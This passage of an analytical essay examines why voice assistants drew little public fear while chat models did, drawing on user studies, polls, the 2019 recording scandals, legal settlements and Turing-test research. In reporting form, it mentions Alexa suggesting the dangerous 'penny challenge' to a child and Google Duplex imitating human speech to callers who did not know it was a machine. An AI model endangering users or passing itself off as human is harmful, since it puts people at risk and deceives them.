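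Every participant who got web search results instead of an action saw this as a failure. One man asked Siri for sloe gin recipes and got a link to a website. He concluded that it was "literally just replacing my finger on a keyboard". Another asked about today's weather and then about tomorrow's, and Siri offered to search the web for "what about tomorrow". Cortana's designers had built it to carry details from one question to the next, but these users generally found that assistants lost the context.

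People also adapted their speech to the assistant, dropping unnecessary words, speaking more slowly and in some cases changing their accent. One user had worked out that saying "weather" was enough, since Siri seemed to ignore the words around it. Having to speak in keywords constantly reminded people that the assistant did not understand language as a person does.

This learning was incomplete. Half of the participants said they did not know what their assistant could do. Some felt overwhelmed by the possibilities, while others assumed there were very few. People with less technical knowledge started with higher expectations and were more likely to call Siri "he" or "she". Yet all 14 participants, including those who did not know what their assistant could do, regarded assistants as crude tools with a limited capacity to learn.

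People probably also had little reason to wonder where the technology was heading because they used voice assistants for a few seconds at a time, while thinking about something else. Participants mostly used them while cycling, driving or looking after children, and concentrated on them only when playing or testing what they could do. All but three thought of the assistant as entertaining or gimmicky rather than as one of their phone's main applications.

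Many other people hardly used an assistant after trying it. *What can I help you with?* (Cowan, Pantidi and colleagues, 2017) cites a survey in which 98% of iPhone users had tried Siri but only 30% used it regularly. For the study, 20 people at a university, most of them infrequent users, completed six tasks with Siri and then discussed it in groups. Several were impressed, although participants often needed more than one attempt. Siri's human qualities led participants to compare it with a human assistant, which made them notice what it could not do.

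Some people still saw a voice assistant as more than an object after they got used to it. *"Phantom Friend" or "Just a Box with Information"* (Pradhan, Findlater and Lazar, 2019) studied seven people aged 65 to 83 who had never used a voice assistant and who kept an Echo Dot, a small version of the Echo, for three weeks. They sometimes thought of it as an object and sometimes as more like a person, depending partly on how promptly it responded and whether they wanted company. People could treat an assistant as a companion without finding it threatening.

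These were small studies of everyday use, so they can show that the assistants' failures lowered expectations but not that they prevented fear. Attitudes could also have shaped use, if people who disliked the idea of talking machines avoided them. Many Americans in Monmouth's 2015 poll were already worried about AI in general, so whatever reassurance people got from assistants did not extend that far. Experience with weak assistants may explain why people did not apply this worry to the assistants themselves.

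### The brief unease about Siri

When Apple announced Siri in 2011, people had not yet learned its limits. That day, "Skynet", the hostile machine intelligence in the *Terminator* films, briefly trended on Twitter. Gizmodo's *Apple introduces Siri, which freaks everyone out* (2022) describes people reacting as if the robots were finally going to take over.

Reports from the time suggest a more playful mood, and many of the Skynet posts were jokes. *Siri gives iPhone 4S sass* (2011), published nine days after the announcement, called the assistant quick-witted and entertaining. A website that collected its odd replies already had thousands of followers. Apple had also prepared for comparisons with science fiction. *Will a Sense of Humor Draw Users to Siri Virtual Personal Assistant?* (Scott, 2011) noted that when users said "Open the pod bay doors", a line from *2001: A Space Odyssey*, Siri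 slowly replied "I'm afraid I can't do that". Apple probably would not have included this joke if it had expected serious fear.

Voice assistants did cause some serious unease. In Rutgers' *Is iPhone's Personal Assistant a Little Too Personal?*, the media scholar Sinnreich worried that people were becoming "emotionally vulnerable to things that do not feel back" and handing power to a few large corporations and governments. He compared the situation to "every science fiction movie you've ever seen". But the same article described the technology behind Siri as neither very novel nor very complicated.

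Complaints about reliability soon followed. On 4 November 2011, three weeks after the phone went on sale, Elmer-DeWitt reported a five-hour Siri outage under the headline *Artificial stupidity* (2011). In December, his *Could Siri really help Santa?* (2011) found the assistant much less reliable than Apple's advertisements suggested. Gizmodo's *Siri Is Apple's Broken Promise* recalled expecting "the first true consumer-grade AI". By late January, *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To Siri?* (2012) estimated from personal experience that Siri had recently been failing about 50% of the time, and warned that many people would permanently stop using a feature after a few failures. Luger and Sellen's interviews later supported that warning.

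Scientific American's *Why Siri Is Still the Future* also recalls a craze followed by a backlash. Within four months of Siri's announcement, technology writers were mostly complaining that it could do too little. Their articles don't measure public opinion, but they show Siri looking less formidable with use, whereas pollsters recorded rising general concern about AI in the early months after ChatGPT's release.

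People continued to have a low opinion of voice assistants. The New York Times article describes them as the butt of jokes, including a 2018 *Saturday Night Live* sketch about a smart speaker for older people. In March 2023 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called voice assistants "dumb as a rock". Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and so had an interest in making voice assistants look bad, but the complaint was already familiar.

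### Whether people knew that assistants were AI

Most people recognised voice assistants as AI, at least when a pollster asked, so not knowing that they were AI probably doesn't explain why people were calm about them. In its 2018 survey, GovAI showed some respondents ten technologies and asked which of them used AI. Of these respondents, 63% chose virtual assistants and 55% chose smart speakers. Only social robots scored higher than virtual assistants, at 64%, while driverless cars got 56%.

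The true share of people who thought virtual assistants used AI may be higher than 63%. When GovAI asked other respondents which of the same technologies used robotics, only 68% chose industrial robots, which are robots by definition. GovAI also found that inattentive respondents were more likely to leave items unselected. If about a third of people could miss industrial robots, 63% may be close to the highest figure this kind of question could produce. Failure to recognise virtual assistants as AI can therefore explain at most part of the lack of public alarm about them.

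The AI effect, the tendency to stop calling a technology AI once it is commonplace, is a better explanation for some other products. In GovAI's survey, most respondents did not think that Google Search, Google Translate, Facebook's photo tagging or the recommendations on Netflix and Amazon used AI. GovAI suggests that the AI effect could be the reason, but it could equally be that people weren't paying attention or never knew how these products worked. A single survey can't distinguish these explanations, because it can't show whether people used to call these products AI.

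A weaker version of the effect could still apply to assistants. People might agree that Siri uses AI but picture something else when they hear the term. In August 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 US adult citizens what first came to mind when they thought of AI. The most common themes among answers in people's own words were chatbots, robots and virtual assistants. Assistants were evidently still part of people's idea of AI after more than a decade of use, although some respondents may have used "virtual assistant" to mean ChatGPT.

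YouGov then gave the same people ten options and asked which came to mind first. Twenty percent chose robotic automation systems, 13% text-generation tools and 10% customer support chatbots. People aged 45 and over were most likely to think of robotics, while younger adults were more likely to think of text generation.

In *What do Americans think AI is?*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked 5,119 US adults which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. The most common answer by February 2026 was chatbots, which about three in ten named either in general or by brand. Only 8% mentioned robots or science fiction. Their account of the leading answers does not mention voice assistants.

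The change since 2023 may be smaller than these figures suggest, because the two surveys asked differently. YouGov's respondents chose from a fixed list, which reminded them of robotic automation and split chatbots between two options that together got 23%, while Pew's respondents answered in their own words. The results still affect how to read the polls on concern. Someone who told a pollster in 2015 that AI worried them may well have been picturing a film robot. By 2026 many people were picturing a kind of program that about half of US adults had used.

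## Worry about recording and personal data

Voice assistants looked too limited to be dangerous, but they depended on an always-on microphone. Most of the concern pollsters found was about who could hear the recordings and what companies did with them.

### What people told pollsters

In 2017, Americans who did not use voice assistants cited lack of interest more often than privacy concerns. Olmstead reports that 61% of the non-users Pew surveyed that year said they were just not interested, while 27% said they were concerned about privacy. About as many (28%) said they had no device with the feature, and 18% said assistants were too complicated.

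Pew Research Center's *5 things to know about Americans and their smart speakers* reports that in June 2019 a quarter of US adults had a smart speaker at home, and 54% of these owners were very or somewhat concerned about how much personal data it collected. Two-thirds of owners did not want their speaker to cater better to their interests if that meant collecting more information. Only 25% of Americans thought it acceptable for manufacturers to give customers' recordings to the police for criminal investigations, while 49% accepted the government collecting data on all Americans to assess terrorist threats.

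*The Smart Audio Report Spring 2022* (National Public Media, 2022) and its earlier editions form the longest series on device owners. National Public Media sells sponsorship for the US broadcaster NPR, so it had little reason to exaggerate public dislike of the devices.

| Smart speaker owners who | 2017 | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are bothered that it is always listening | 38% | 51% | 47% |
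| Worry that hackers could use it to reach their home or personal information | 48% | 58% | 52% |
| Worry that it could let the government listen to private conversations | 48% | 49% | 43% |

All three worries were highest in 2019. If the 812 owners surveyed that year and the 1,190 surveyed in 2022 were random samples, a difference of up to about 4.5 points could be due to chance. Worry about hackers and the government fell by more than that, but the third worry fell only from 51% to 47%. The group of owners also changed, since the share of adults with a smart speaker rose from 16% to 35% over the five years.

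The change was larger among people who did not own a speaker but were interested in one. National Public Media found that the share who said the speaker's constant listening had kept them from buying one rose from 36% in 2017 to 55% in 2019. Over the same period, the share who said they had not bought one because they did not understand what it was fell from 48% to 22%.

### The revelations of 2019

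On 10 April 2019 Bloomberg reported that thousands of people working for Amazon were listening to recordings from Echo owners' homes and offices. These workers included employees and contractors in Boston, Costa Rica, India and Romania, according to Privacy International's *Hey Alexa, what do Amazon workers know about me?*. They transcribed and annotated the recordings, which Amazon used to improve Alexa's understanding of speech.

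In July, VRT NWS's *Google employees are eavesdropping, even in your living room* reported that a worker for one of Google's subcontractors had let the Belgian broadcaster's journalists hear more than a thousand recordings. In 153 of them, nobody had given the command that was supposed to start the recording. These included bedroom conversations, arguments and business calls. Google had replaced users' names with serial numbers, but the journalists identified several people from addresses and other details in the recordings, then played the clips to them. One couple recognised the voices of their son and grandchild.

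Google told VRT that its language experts reviewed only about 0.2% of recordings and that the work was crucial to developing the technology. In its first response to the leak, quoted by Search Engine Land, the company promised to review its safeguards "to prevent misconduct like this from happening again".

Later that month, a whistleblower told the Guardian that Apple's contractors regularly heard Siri recordings of medical consultations, business deals, sexual encounters and apparent crimes. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019), Apple replied that reviewers heard only 1% of Siri activations, that the clips lasted a few seconds and that nothing linked them to users' Apple accounts. Similar stories about Microsoft, Facebook and the messaging company LINE appeared that year.

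Apple made the clearest changes. It suspended the reviews within about a week, and on 28 August it apologised for not "fully living up to our high ideals" (Reisinger, 2019, *Apple Opts Out of Saving Siri Recordings by Default*). From that autumn, it would keep recordings only from users who opted in, have its own employees review them, and delete any that Siri had made by accident (Consumer Reports, 2019). Amazon let users opt out of human review. Google had already changed Assistant's default settings in 2018 so that it did not automatically keep what people said.

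Public concern rose during these months. The trade news site Voicebot surveyed more than 1,000 US adults about smart speakers each January. The share who were moderately or very concerned about the privacy risks rose from 46% in 2019 to 53% in 2020, according to *Privacy Concerns Rise Significantly as 1-in-3 Consumers Cite it as Reason*. Voicebot attributed the rise to the revelations. Carnegie Mellon University's *Smart speakers & privacy choices* gives this some support, showing that US Google searches for "Alexa privacy" peaked in April 2019, the month of the Bloomberg report.

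But the worry had started to grow before any of these stories appeared. When Voicebot asked people why they had not bought a speaker, the share who feared that it would record them rose from 16% in 2018 to 23% in January 2019. It reached 33% by January 2020, and the revelations probably sped up the rise.

Worries about recording did not stop people from buying smart speakers. Ownership rose from 21% of US adults in 2019 to 27% in 2020, the largest yearly increase between 2017 and 2022. In May 2019, a month after the Bloomberg story, 69% of owners used their speaker every day, even though about half were bothered by its constant listening.

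### Penalties and settlements

Legal consequences came years later, in May 2023, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, announced a settlement with Amazon over Alexa. In its complaint, the government accused Amazon of keeping children's voice recordings indefinitely unless a parent asked for their deletion, and of sometimes keeping written transcripts even then. It also accused Amazon of improving Alexa with data it had kept unlawfully. Children's recordings were particularly useful for training because children speak differently from adults.

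Amazon agreed to pay a $25 million penalty. The final court order required it to delete child profiles unused for 18 months, unless a parent asked to keep them, and to tell users how it stored and deleted their data, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*. The FTC's proposed terms also barred the company from using voice data to improve any product after a user had asked Amazon to delete it. Amazon disputed the claims and denied breaking the law.

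Apple's case began as a private lawsuit in 2019, after the Guardian's report. In January 2025 the company agreed to pay $95 million without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement covered people in the United States whose private conversations Siri had picked up by accident between September 2014 and the end of 2024. They could claim up to $20 per device for at most five devices, and their lawyers could ask for up to $28.6 million, according to Courthouse News' *Judge approves $95 million Apple settlement over Siri privacy case* (2025).

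*$95M Apple Siri Settlement, Approved by Court, Resolves Class Action Lawsuit* notes that Apple also agreed to delete individual Siri recordings from before October 2019 and explain on a web page how users could opt in to sharing new ones. The court gave final approval in October 2025, according to *The Courts Granted Final Approval for Apple Siri Litigation for $95 Million*, a notice from Lowey, one of the plaintiffs' law firms. The settlement paid about $8 a device the following January. CBS News' *Got a bank deposit from "Lopez Voice Assistant"?* told recipients that the payment was not a scam.

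Google settled a similar lawsuit for $68 million. About 1.49 million people filed claims, according to *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval* (Rijo, 2026). Buyers of Google devices could expect roughly $18 to $56 each, while people claiming only for invasion of privacy could expect $2 to $10.

In May 2026, Apple settled a lawsuit over the late arrival of AI features it had advertised for Siri. It agreed to pay $250 million, much more than in the earlier settlement, according to MacRumors' *Siri Settlement Approved* (2026). This shows that Siri's limitations could also lead to an expensive legal claim. The two sums don't show which issue the public cared about more, because settlements reflect the strength of legal claims as well as the size of a grievance.

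### Why the worry stayed with privacy

Worry about recordings did not grow into fear of talking machines, because people had someone else to blame. In the 2019 scandals, employees and contractors did the listening, and the assistant only picked up the sound. Companies could also respond to this complaint by changing a default setting or apologising, which would have done little to ease a fear of machine intelligence.

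The stories may even have made assistants look less intelligent. Amazon advertised Alexa as "always getting smarter", and readers now learned that this took thousands of people typing out what customers had said. Newcomb (2019) explained the practice in the Fortune article *The ‘Less Sexy Side’ of A.I*, saying that AI needs human reviewers to become smarter.

The surveys probably exaggerate how much of the worry was about privacy. National Public Media asked owners whether they agreed with statements about hackers, constant listening, the government and trust in manufacturers, but none of the statements described the device itself as frightening. Interviews are a useful check because people can raise their own complaints. In *Smart speakers research*, a study for Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, the most common complaint was that speakers ignored commands or did the wrong thing.

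Privacy law also let people turn a general unease into specific claims against specific companies. The US law on children's data dates from 1998, and the lawsuit against Google relied partly on existing wiretapping laws. The main cases ended between 2023 and 2026, so their results cannot explain why people were calm in 2019. In the Google case, the judge at first refused to certify the groups whose claims were about privacy itself. Only the buyers of devices could sue as a group, for breach of contract and unfair business practices, so the complaint that went furthest was that customers had not got what they paid for.

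The harm was also hard to see. An owner usually could not tell whether a stranger had heard a particular recording, and any embarrassment affected one household at a time. In another lawsuit against Amazon, a federal judge in Seattle found that the company's statements about accidental recordings may have misled customers for a time, but that no reasonable jury could find from the evidence that this had harmed them, Top Class Actions (2026) reported. The users who sued have asked the court to reinstate their claim as a group, which Amazon opposes, according to Law360's *Garner et al v. Amazon.com Inc et al*.

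The Future of Privacy Forum's *Award-Winning Paper* summarises research in which smart speaker users did not see their stored recordings as a grave threat to their privacy. They seemed more protective of other people's privacy than of their own. People are unlikely to dread a hazard they see as minor and limited to individuals the way they dread a possible catastrophe.

Some owners' calm about privacy was closer to resignation. In *Alexa, Are You Listening?*, Lau, Zimmerman and Schaub (2018) interviewed 17 smart speaker users, who also kept diaries, and 17 non-users. Users expressed few privacy concerns, but their reasons often showed an incomplete understanding of the risks. They gave up privacy for convenience, some after thinking about it and others because they felt they had little privacy left. They rarely used the devices' privacy controls, which did not suit their needs. Many non-users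 saw no use for the speakers or did not trust the companies that made them.

This study also suggests that choice mattered. People who distrusted the companies could decide not to buy a speaker, so the most worried were probably underrepresented among owners. However, the interviews took place before the 2019 revelations, and some of the calm depended on ignorance. *Feature Creep or Just Plain Creepy?* reports that people were surprised to learn that Amazon's workers analysed Alexa recordings. Ownership kept rising after people found out, which suggests that ignorance was not the main reason they accepted the devices.

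Voice assistants' friendly manner may also have helped keep alarm low. Liu, Cheon and colleagues (2025), in *A study on innovation resistance of artificial intelligence voice assistants*, surveyed 419 users and found that those more worried about privacy saw assistants as riskier and were more reluctant to use them. The link between privacy worries and perceived risk was weaker among users who saw assistants as social, friendly and likeable. The researchers questioned people only once, so feeling safe with an assistant may also have led people to like it more.

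People may have interpreted their unease about voice assistants as a worry about privacy because privacy was already a familiar concern. This seems more likely than that worry about microphones displaced worry about AI, which the evidence here doesn't show. People can worry about both, and Monmouth's 2015 poll had already found many Americans worried about AI in general.

### When the device itself seemed to misbehave

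In March 2018, Echo owners reported that Alexa was laughing for no apparent reason, sometimes at night. Many found it eerie, and for once an assistant seemed to be acting on its own. Amazon said that Alexa had mistakenly heard the command "Alexa, laugh". The company changed the command to "Alexa, can you laugh?", which was harder to trigger by accident, and had the assistant say "Sure, I can laugh" before laughing.

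The second incident, in December 2021, could have killed someone. A ten-year-old American girl asked an Echo for a challenge, and Alexa suggested plugging a phone charger halfway into a wall socket and touching a penny to the exposed prongs. Alexa had taken the instructions from a web page, and the "penny challenge" had already been circulating on social media. The girl did not try it, and Amazon said it had quickly fixed the error.

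Neither incident gave people much reason to expect worse, because each had an ordinary explanation. The unexpected laugh came from Alexa mishearing, which owners were used to, although the result was stranger than usual. The penny suggestion was far more dangerous, but a person had written the instructions, and Alexa had repeated them without detecting the danger. Amazon could block that answer, and the mistake didn't suggest that Alexa was becoming more capable.

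## Fluent answers on any subject

People who used a chat model quickly saw that it wrote natural, connected language and would answer on almost any subject. ChatGPT brought both abilities to the public together, but a few earlier systems had something close to one without the other.

### How a chat model produces text

A large language model works with tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) describes the first stage of training, in which the model predicts a hidden token from the ones before it. The training software compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the error. The software repeats this across a massive amount of web text.

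The trained model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole passage x₁ to xₙ:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The program writes by picking a likely token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. The quality of the text depends on how good the predictions are. Mahowald and colleagues compare how several programs continued the words "The meaning of life is". A simple one, based only on the three-word sequences in *Moby-Dick*, added "gulped and gone, bleeds with keenest anguish". GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, produced grammatical sentences that made little sense together. A version of its successor, GPT-3, produced an answer that a person could plausibly have written.

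A model trained only to predict text continues what it is given, so it might follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. Developers therefore tune it further. For ChatGPT, people wrote example conversations and ranked alternative answers, and more training made the model more likely to produce the kinds of answer they preferred.

Learning to predict the next word makes a model both fluent and general, because it has to pick up the patterns of recipes, contracts and sonnets to predict the words in each. Mahowald and colleagues point out that people put so much of their knowledge and reasoning into language that a model can learn a good deal of it from text. A request for a wedding toast goes through the same process as a question about the weather, so nobody has to define an intent and slots for it.

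When a voice assistant couldn't answer a question, it apologized or showed a page of search results, so users could see where its abilities ended. A chat model can always produce another token, so when it lacks the answer, it often writes a readable but wrong one. Chat models therefore lacked many of the obvious failures that had made Siri look harmless.

### Good language taken for good thinking

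People normally assume that a thinking person produced any sentence they hear, and for most of history they were right. Mahowald and colleagues argue that this habit leads people to the fallacy that anything good at language must also be good at thinking.

The fallacy is much older than chat models. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that held typed conversations by finding keywords and rearranging the user's words. One rule looked for "you" followed later by "me". Given "It seems that you hate me", the program kept "hate", put a stock phrase in front of it and printed "What makes you think I hate you".

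ELIZA usually played a psychotherapist, because a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the therapist has a reason for asking. Users made the same assumption about the program, and Weizenbaum observed that they were supplying the knowledge, insight and reasoning they credited it with. Some were hard to convince that it was not human. This tendency is now called the ELIZA effect, which *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) defines as crediting systems that use natural language with far more complicated abilities than they have.

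Weizenbaum wrote that once someone explains a program in plain language, "its magic crumbles away" and the observer thinks "I could have written that". With voice assistants, people could get some of the explanation for themselves. The user who found that Siri needed only the word "weather" had worked out part of how it worked. Anyone can grasp that chat models predict the next word, but knowing this doesn't help much in guessing what they will write or be able to do. Explanation made ELIZA look trivial, but it may do less to reassure people about ChatGPT.

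There are good reasons not to infer thought from language. Mahowald and colleagues distinguish formal linguistic competence, the knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, from functional competence, the ability to use language in the world. Functional competence draws on reasoning, knowledge and social understanding. In people, the two depend on different brain mechanisms. Some patients who have lost almost all language to severe aphasia can still play chess and do arithmetic. The researchers concluded that the language models of the time had largely mastered formal competence in English, but that their functional competence was patchy.

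That verdict is now out of date because later models reason far better. People who took ChatGPT's good prose in 2022 as proof of good thinking were reasoning badly, and they overrated the program. Their conclusion was closer to the truth as a guess about where the technology was heading.

### How people judge machine-written text

By the time ChatGPT came out, people already had trouble recognising a machine's writing. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) asked 4,600 participants whether a person or a language model had written personal profiles of the kind found on job, dating and home-rental sites. In the three main experiments, participants answered correctly 50% to 52% of the time, about what guessing would achieve. Neither a cash incentive nor immediate feedback brought their accuracy much above chance.

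Participants tended to take family topics and the first person as signs of a human author, but neither was reliable. They also associated grammatical mistakes with machines, although people had made more of them. Jakesch and colleagues then selected machine-written profiles that matched these beliefs. Participants judged 65.7% of these to be human-written, compared with 51.7% of the profiles that people had written. The researchers concluded that more humanlike text need not mean a more intelligent machine.

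The language models in these experiments predate ChatGPT, so machines could write good prose before the public became alarmed. But nobody is alarmed by a machine's writing if they think a person wrote it. When people used ChatGPT, they knew the fluent text came from a computer.

Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, tested whether programs can pass for people in conversation. Participants chatted for five minutes with either a person or a program and then said which they thought it was. They judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, ELIZA 22% and actual humans 67%. Style and social or emotional cues seemed to influence their decisions more than signs of intelligence did.

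A later experiment was stricter, because participants talked to a person and a program at the same time and had to choose between them. According to Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, participants picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it had instructions to adopt a humanlike persona. They picked GPT-4o, which had no such instructions, only 21% of the time. ELIZA got 23%. A fluent model with very wide knowledge was thus no better at passing for human than a keyword program from 1966. ChatGPT did not pretend to be a person either, so the alarm about it probably owed little to people mistaking it for one. (They could still have thought that it had goals or feelings, which is a different belief.)

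Fluent text affects how much people believe a machine. For *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 Americans questions that language models had answered, along with the models' explanations. Participants estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers measured how well these estimates separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Participants who saw ordinary explanations scored about 0.6, while the models' own internal probabilities, which participants couldn't see, scored about 0.75 or slightly more.

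Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at judging the model's answers. They scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure", a difference too small to matter. Many of the questions were hard, and GPT-3.5 got only 55% of its set right. On the multiple-choice questions, participants went along with the model's answer 82% of the time.

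This is good evidence that people overrate a machine that explains itself at length, but the participants showed trust rather than alarm. Someone who overestimates a program may rely on it or worry about it. Fluency could make a threat seem more credible, but the threat itself is more likely to come from the program's generality.

### Work and abilities that people regard as their own

A program that can write about anything competes with people at many kinds of work, including some they value for more than the pay. In January 2023, 72% of Americans told Monmouth University that AI would one day write entire news articles. Most (78%) said this would be bad, and 13% said it would be good. Asked whether students would use programs like ChatGPT to cheat, 65% thought it very likely and another 24% somewhat likely. Readers expect a reporter to have found something out, and teachers expect an essay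 to show what a student has learned. A program that produces the text without the reporting or the learning undermines the purpose of the article or essay.

Monmouth did not ask these questions in 2015, so the answers can't show that opinion changed. Monmouth also asked only how likely cheating was, and a respondent might have considered it certain but unimportant.

The same poll found that people judged machines by the kind of work they would take over. Three-quarters supported using AI for risky jobs such as coal mining, but 64% opposed robotic nurses that would diagnose patients and decide when to give them medicine. Both results were within a percentage point of those from 2015. The public seems to have had settled views about which jobs should remain human. Chat models made machines capable of writing, which many people would count among those jobs.

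In Gallup's *AI*, a later survey of US adults, 59% expected AI to reduce the need for people to do important or creative tasks, while 38% thought it would mostly take over mundane tasks and free people for better ones.

Psychologists who study relations between groups distinguish realistic threats, meaning threats to jobs, resources and safety, from threats to a group's sense of being distinct. In *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat*, Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues (2016) tested whether robots provoke either kind. They showed 311 US adults a four-minute documentary-style film that included an interview with a robot. Depending on the version, the robot was an android with skin, hair and clothes, modelled on its engineer, or a small humanoid that was plainly a machine. Participants heard either that the new robots could outperform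 humans at tasks such as weightlifting, tennis, chess and problem-solving, or only that the robots could do these tasks.

When participants believed that the robots could outperform people, those who had seen the android found robots more threatening to jobs, safety and human uniqueness, and were less willing to support robotics research. When the film made no comparison with human ability, the robot's appearance did not significantly affect how threatening people found it.

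This experiment comes closest to testing human likeness and ability together, and it suggests that the two act in combination. If the same is true of chat models, humanlike language matters mainly when people also think the machine is better than they are. It is uncertain whether the result carries over, because participants reacted to a robot's looks and both robots spoke the same words.

News about AI can also change what people consider human. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes experiments by psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, who listed ten human attributes that AI shares, including logic and the use of language, and ten that seem distinctively human, such as humour, morality and love. About 800 people read an article on either the AI revolution or trees, then rated how essential each attribute was to being human. Those who read about AI rated the distinctive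 attributes higher.

The researchers had also expected readers to play down the attributes that machines share, but readers did not. Language, the most obvious achievement of chat models, kept its importance. The ratings are consistent with people feeling that their uniqueness was under threat, but the main experiment did not measure fear, and an article about machines might simply bring unmachinelike qualities to mind. *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind* (2024) reports that seeing language models as humanlike can strengthen people's perception of their own minds while making mind seem less unique to humans, though people can come to see themselves differently without being alarmed.

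### Google Duplex and IBM's Watson

Google Duplex sounded convincingly human but could handle only a few kinds of phone call, such as restaurant bookings and questions about opening hours. On 8 May 2018, Sundar Pichai played developers a recording in which the program phoned a hair salon and booked an appointment. It paused and said "um" and "mm-hmm", and the person who answered seemed not to realise that the caller was a machine. Google's engineers said that Duplex could not hold a general conversation.

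The outcry that followed was mostly about deception. Critics objected that Google had built a machine to fool the people it called, and had added hesitations to make it more convincing. Within days the company promised that Duplex would identify itself. As with the recordings of voice assistant users, the complaint against the company was specific and so was the remedy, and the argument soon died down. About a month after the demonstration, respondents to GovAI's survey still ranked AI low among global risks.

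IBM's Watson could answer questions on many subjects but could not hold a conversation. In February 2011 it beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the most successful champions of the American television quiz *Jeopardy!*, finishing with $77,147 to their $24,000 and $21,600. The clues covered history, literature, geography and wordplay, and no one could have prepared an answer to each. But Watson received them as text, replied with a word or a short phrase, and could not discuss its answers. One of its mistakes, answering Toronto in a category on US cities, became a joke.

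Jennings wrote under his last answer that he welcomed "our new computer overlords", a line adapted from *The Simpsons*. A machine had beaten people on national television at something they considered a mark of intelligence, but the match had little lasting effect on public opinion. Four years later, few of Monmouth's respondents had heard a lot about recent developments in AI.

Duplex, which spoke convincingly but had a narrow range, caused a short dispute about honesty. Watson, which had wide knowledge but could not hold a conversation, caused a short sensation. This fits the idea that combining conversation with wide knowledge mattered, but neither case is a clean test. Watson answered questions on many subjects but could not write an essay, translate a letter or correct a computer program, so it was only partly general. Duplex spoke well only in conversations its makers could largely predict.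 Almost nobody could try either system at the time, whereas anyone with an internet connection could try ChatGPT, so comparing them can't separate the effect of the combination from the effect of public access.

### Whether generality made people fear for their jobs

Fear for jobs was as high in Monmouth's 2015 poll as in its January 2023 poll, after chat models had arrived, so their generality did not create that fear. The fear should have risen if generality caused the alarm by threatening more occupations. Opposition to the civilian uses of AI that Monmouth asked about in both years either fell or hardly changed. For example, the share who thought self-driving delivery trucks were a bad idea fell from 67% to 62%. Opposition to armed drones grew, but that has little to do with jobs.

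A defender of the explanation could reply that chat models changed whose jobs people thought were at risk. In 2017, workers without a degree worried more than graduates about losing their job to technology. A program that writes reports and code is a new problem for graduates. But in the Swiss surveys of 2022 and 2023, people with less education became more critical of AI, while graduates hardly changed their views. This is evidence against the reply, but it doesn't rule it out, because the surveys included no questions about work.

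January 2023 may also have been too early. ChatGPT was eight weeks old, and few people could have seen it affect anyone's employment. The later figures from Pew Research Center show more movement. The rise between 2024 and 2026 in the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, from 64% to 71%, extended to every age group:

| Age | 2024 | 2026 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 61% | 73% | +12 |
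| 30–49 | 66% | 74% | +8 |
| 50–64 | 69% | 72% | +3 |
| 65 and over | 58% | 63% | +5 |

The rise was largest among people who were starting work or had recently started. Pew also reports that adults under 30 largely expect AI to make creativity and human connection harder to find. Those who use chatbots are as likely to think the tools hurt their own creativity as help it.

These results make generality a plausible cause of the later worry about work, especially among the young. They do not explain the jump in overall concern in the first half of 2023, which came before the worry about work rose. Job loss was already one of the main reasons people gave for their concern in 2021, according to Pew.

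In Gallup's survey, daily users of generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or music, were less alarmed about AI than people who never used it. 71% of daily users called AI just the latest in a long line of technological advances, compared with 35% of people who never used generative AI. Most of the other non-users presumably chose the alternative, that AI is very different and threatens to harm humans and society. This also counts against the idea that seeing what a chat model can do is enough to frighten people. People who dislike AI probably avoid it, which would explain some of the gap, but the figures still suggest that much of the alarm was among people who knew about chat models' abilities from others.

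The gap between users and non-users of voice assistants was smaller, at 27 points compared with 36, but it persisted even though the technology had been familiar for more than a decade.

### Measuring threat by function

Most polls ask about AI as a whole, which makes it hard to compare one kind of system with another. Kieslich, Lünich and Marcinkowski (2020), in *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)*, proposed asking what a system does. They divided AI into recognition, prediction, recommendation and decision-making, and wrote three questions for each. Respondents rated, for example, how threatening they found applications that "recommend a medical treatment", from 1 (non-threatening) to 5 (very threatening).

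In autumn 2019 they tried the scale on 891 members of a German online panel, each of whom considered AI in lending, hiring or medicine. The table gives the average of the three questions for each function.

| Function | Loans | Hiring | Medical treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 3.1 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Prediction | 2.8 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Recommendation | 3.1 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Decision-making | 4.0 | 4.3 | 3.8 |

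Respondents found decision-making the most threatening function in all three fields. In medicine, they were fairly relaxed about machines that recognise or predict disease, but they rated a machine that chose the treatment almost as threatening as one that decided on loans. Kieslich and colleagues suggest that people may dislike losing their autonomy, though they did not test this. The panel was not representative of Germany, and 82% of its members had the highest school-leaving certificate, so the differences between functions are more useful than the scores themselves. Finding a use of AI threatening had only a small effect on how much fear people reported.

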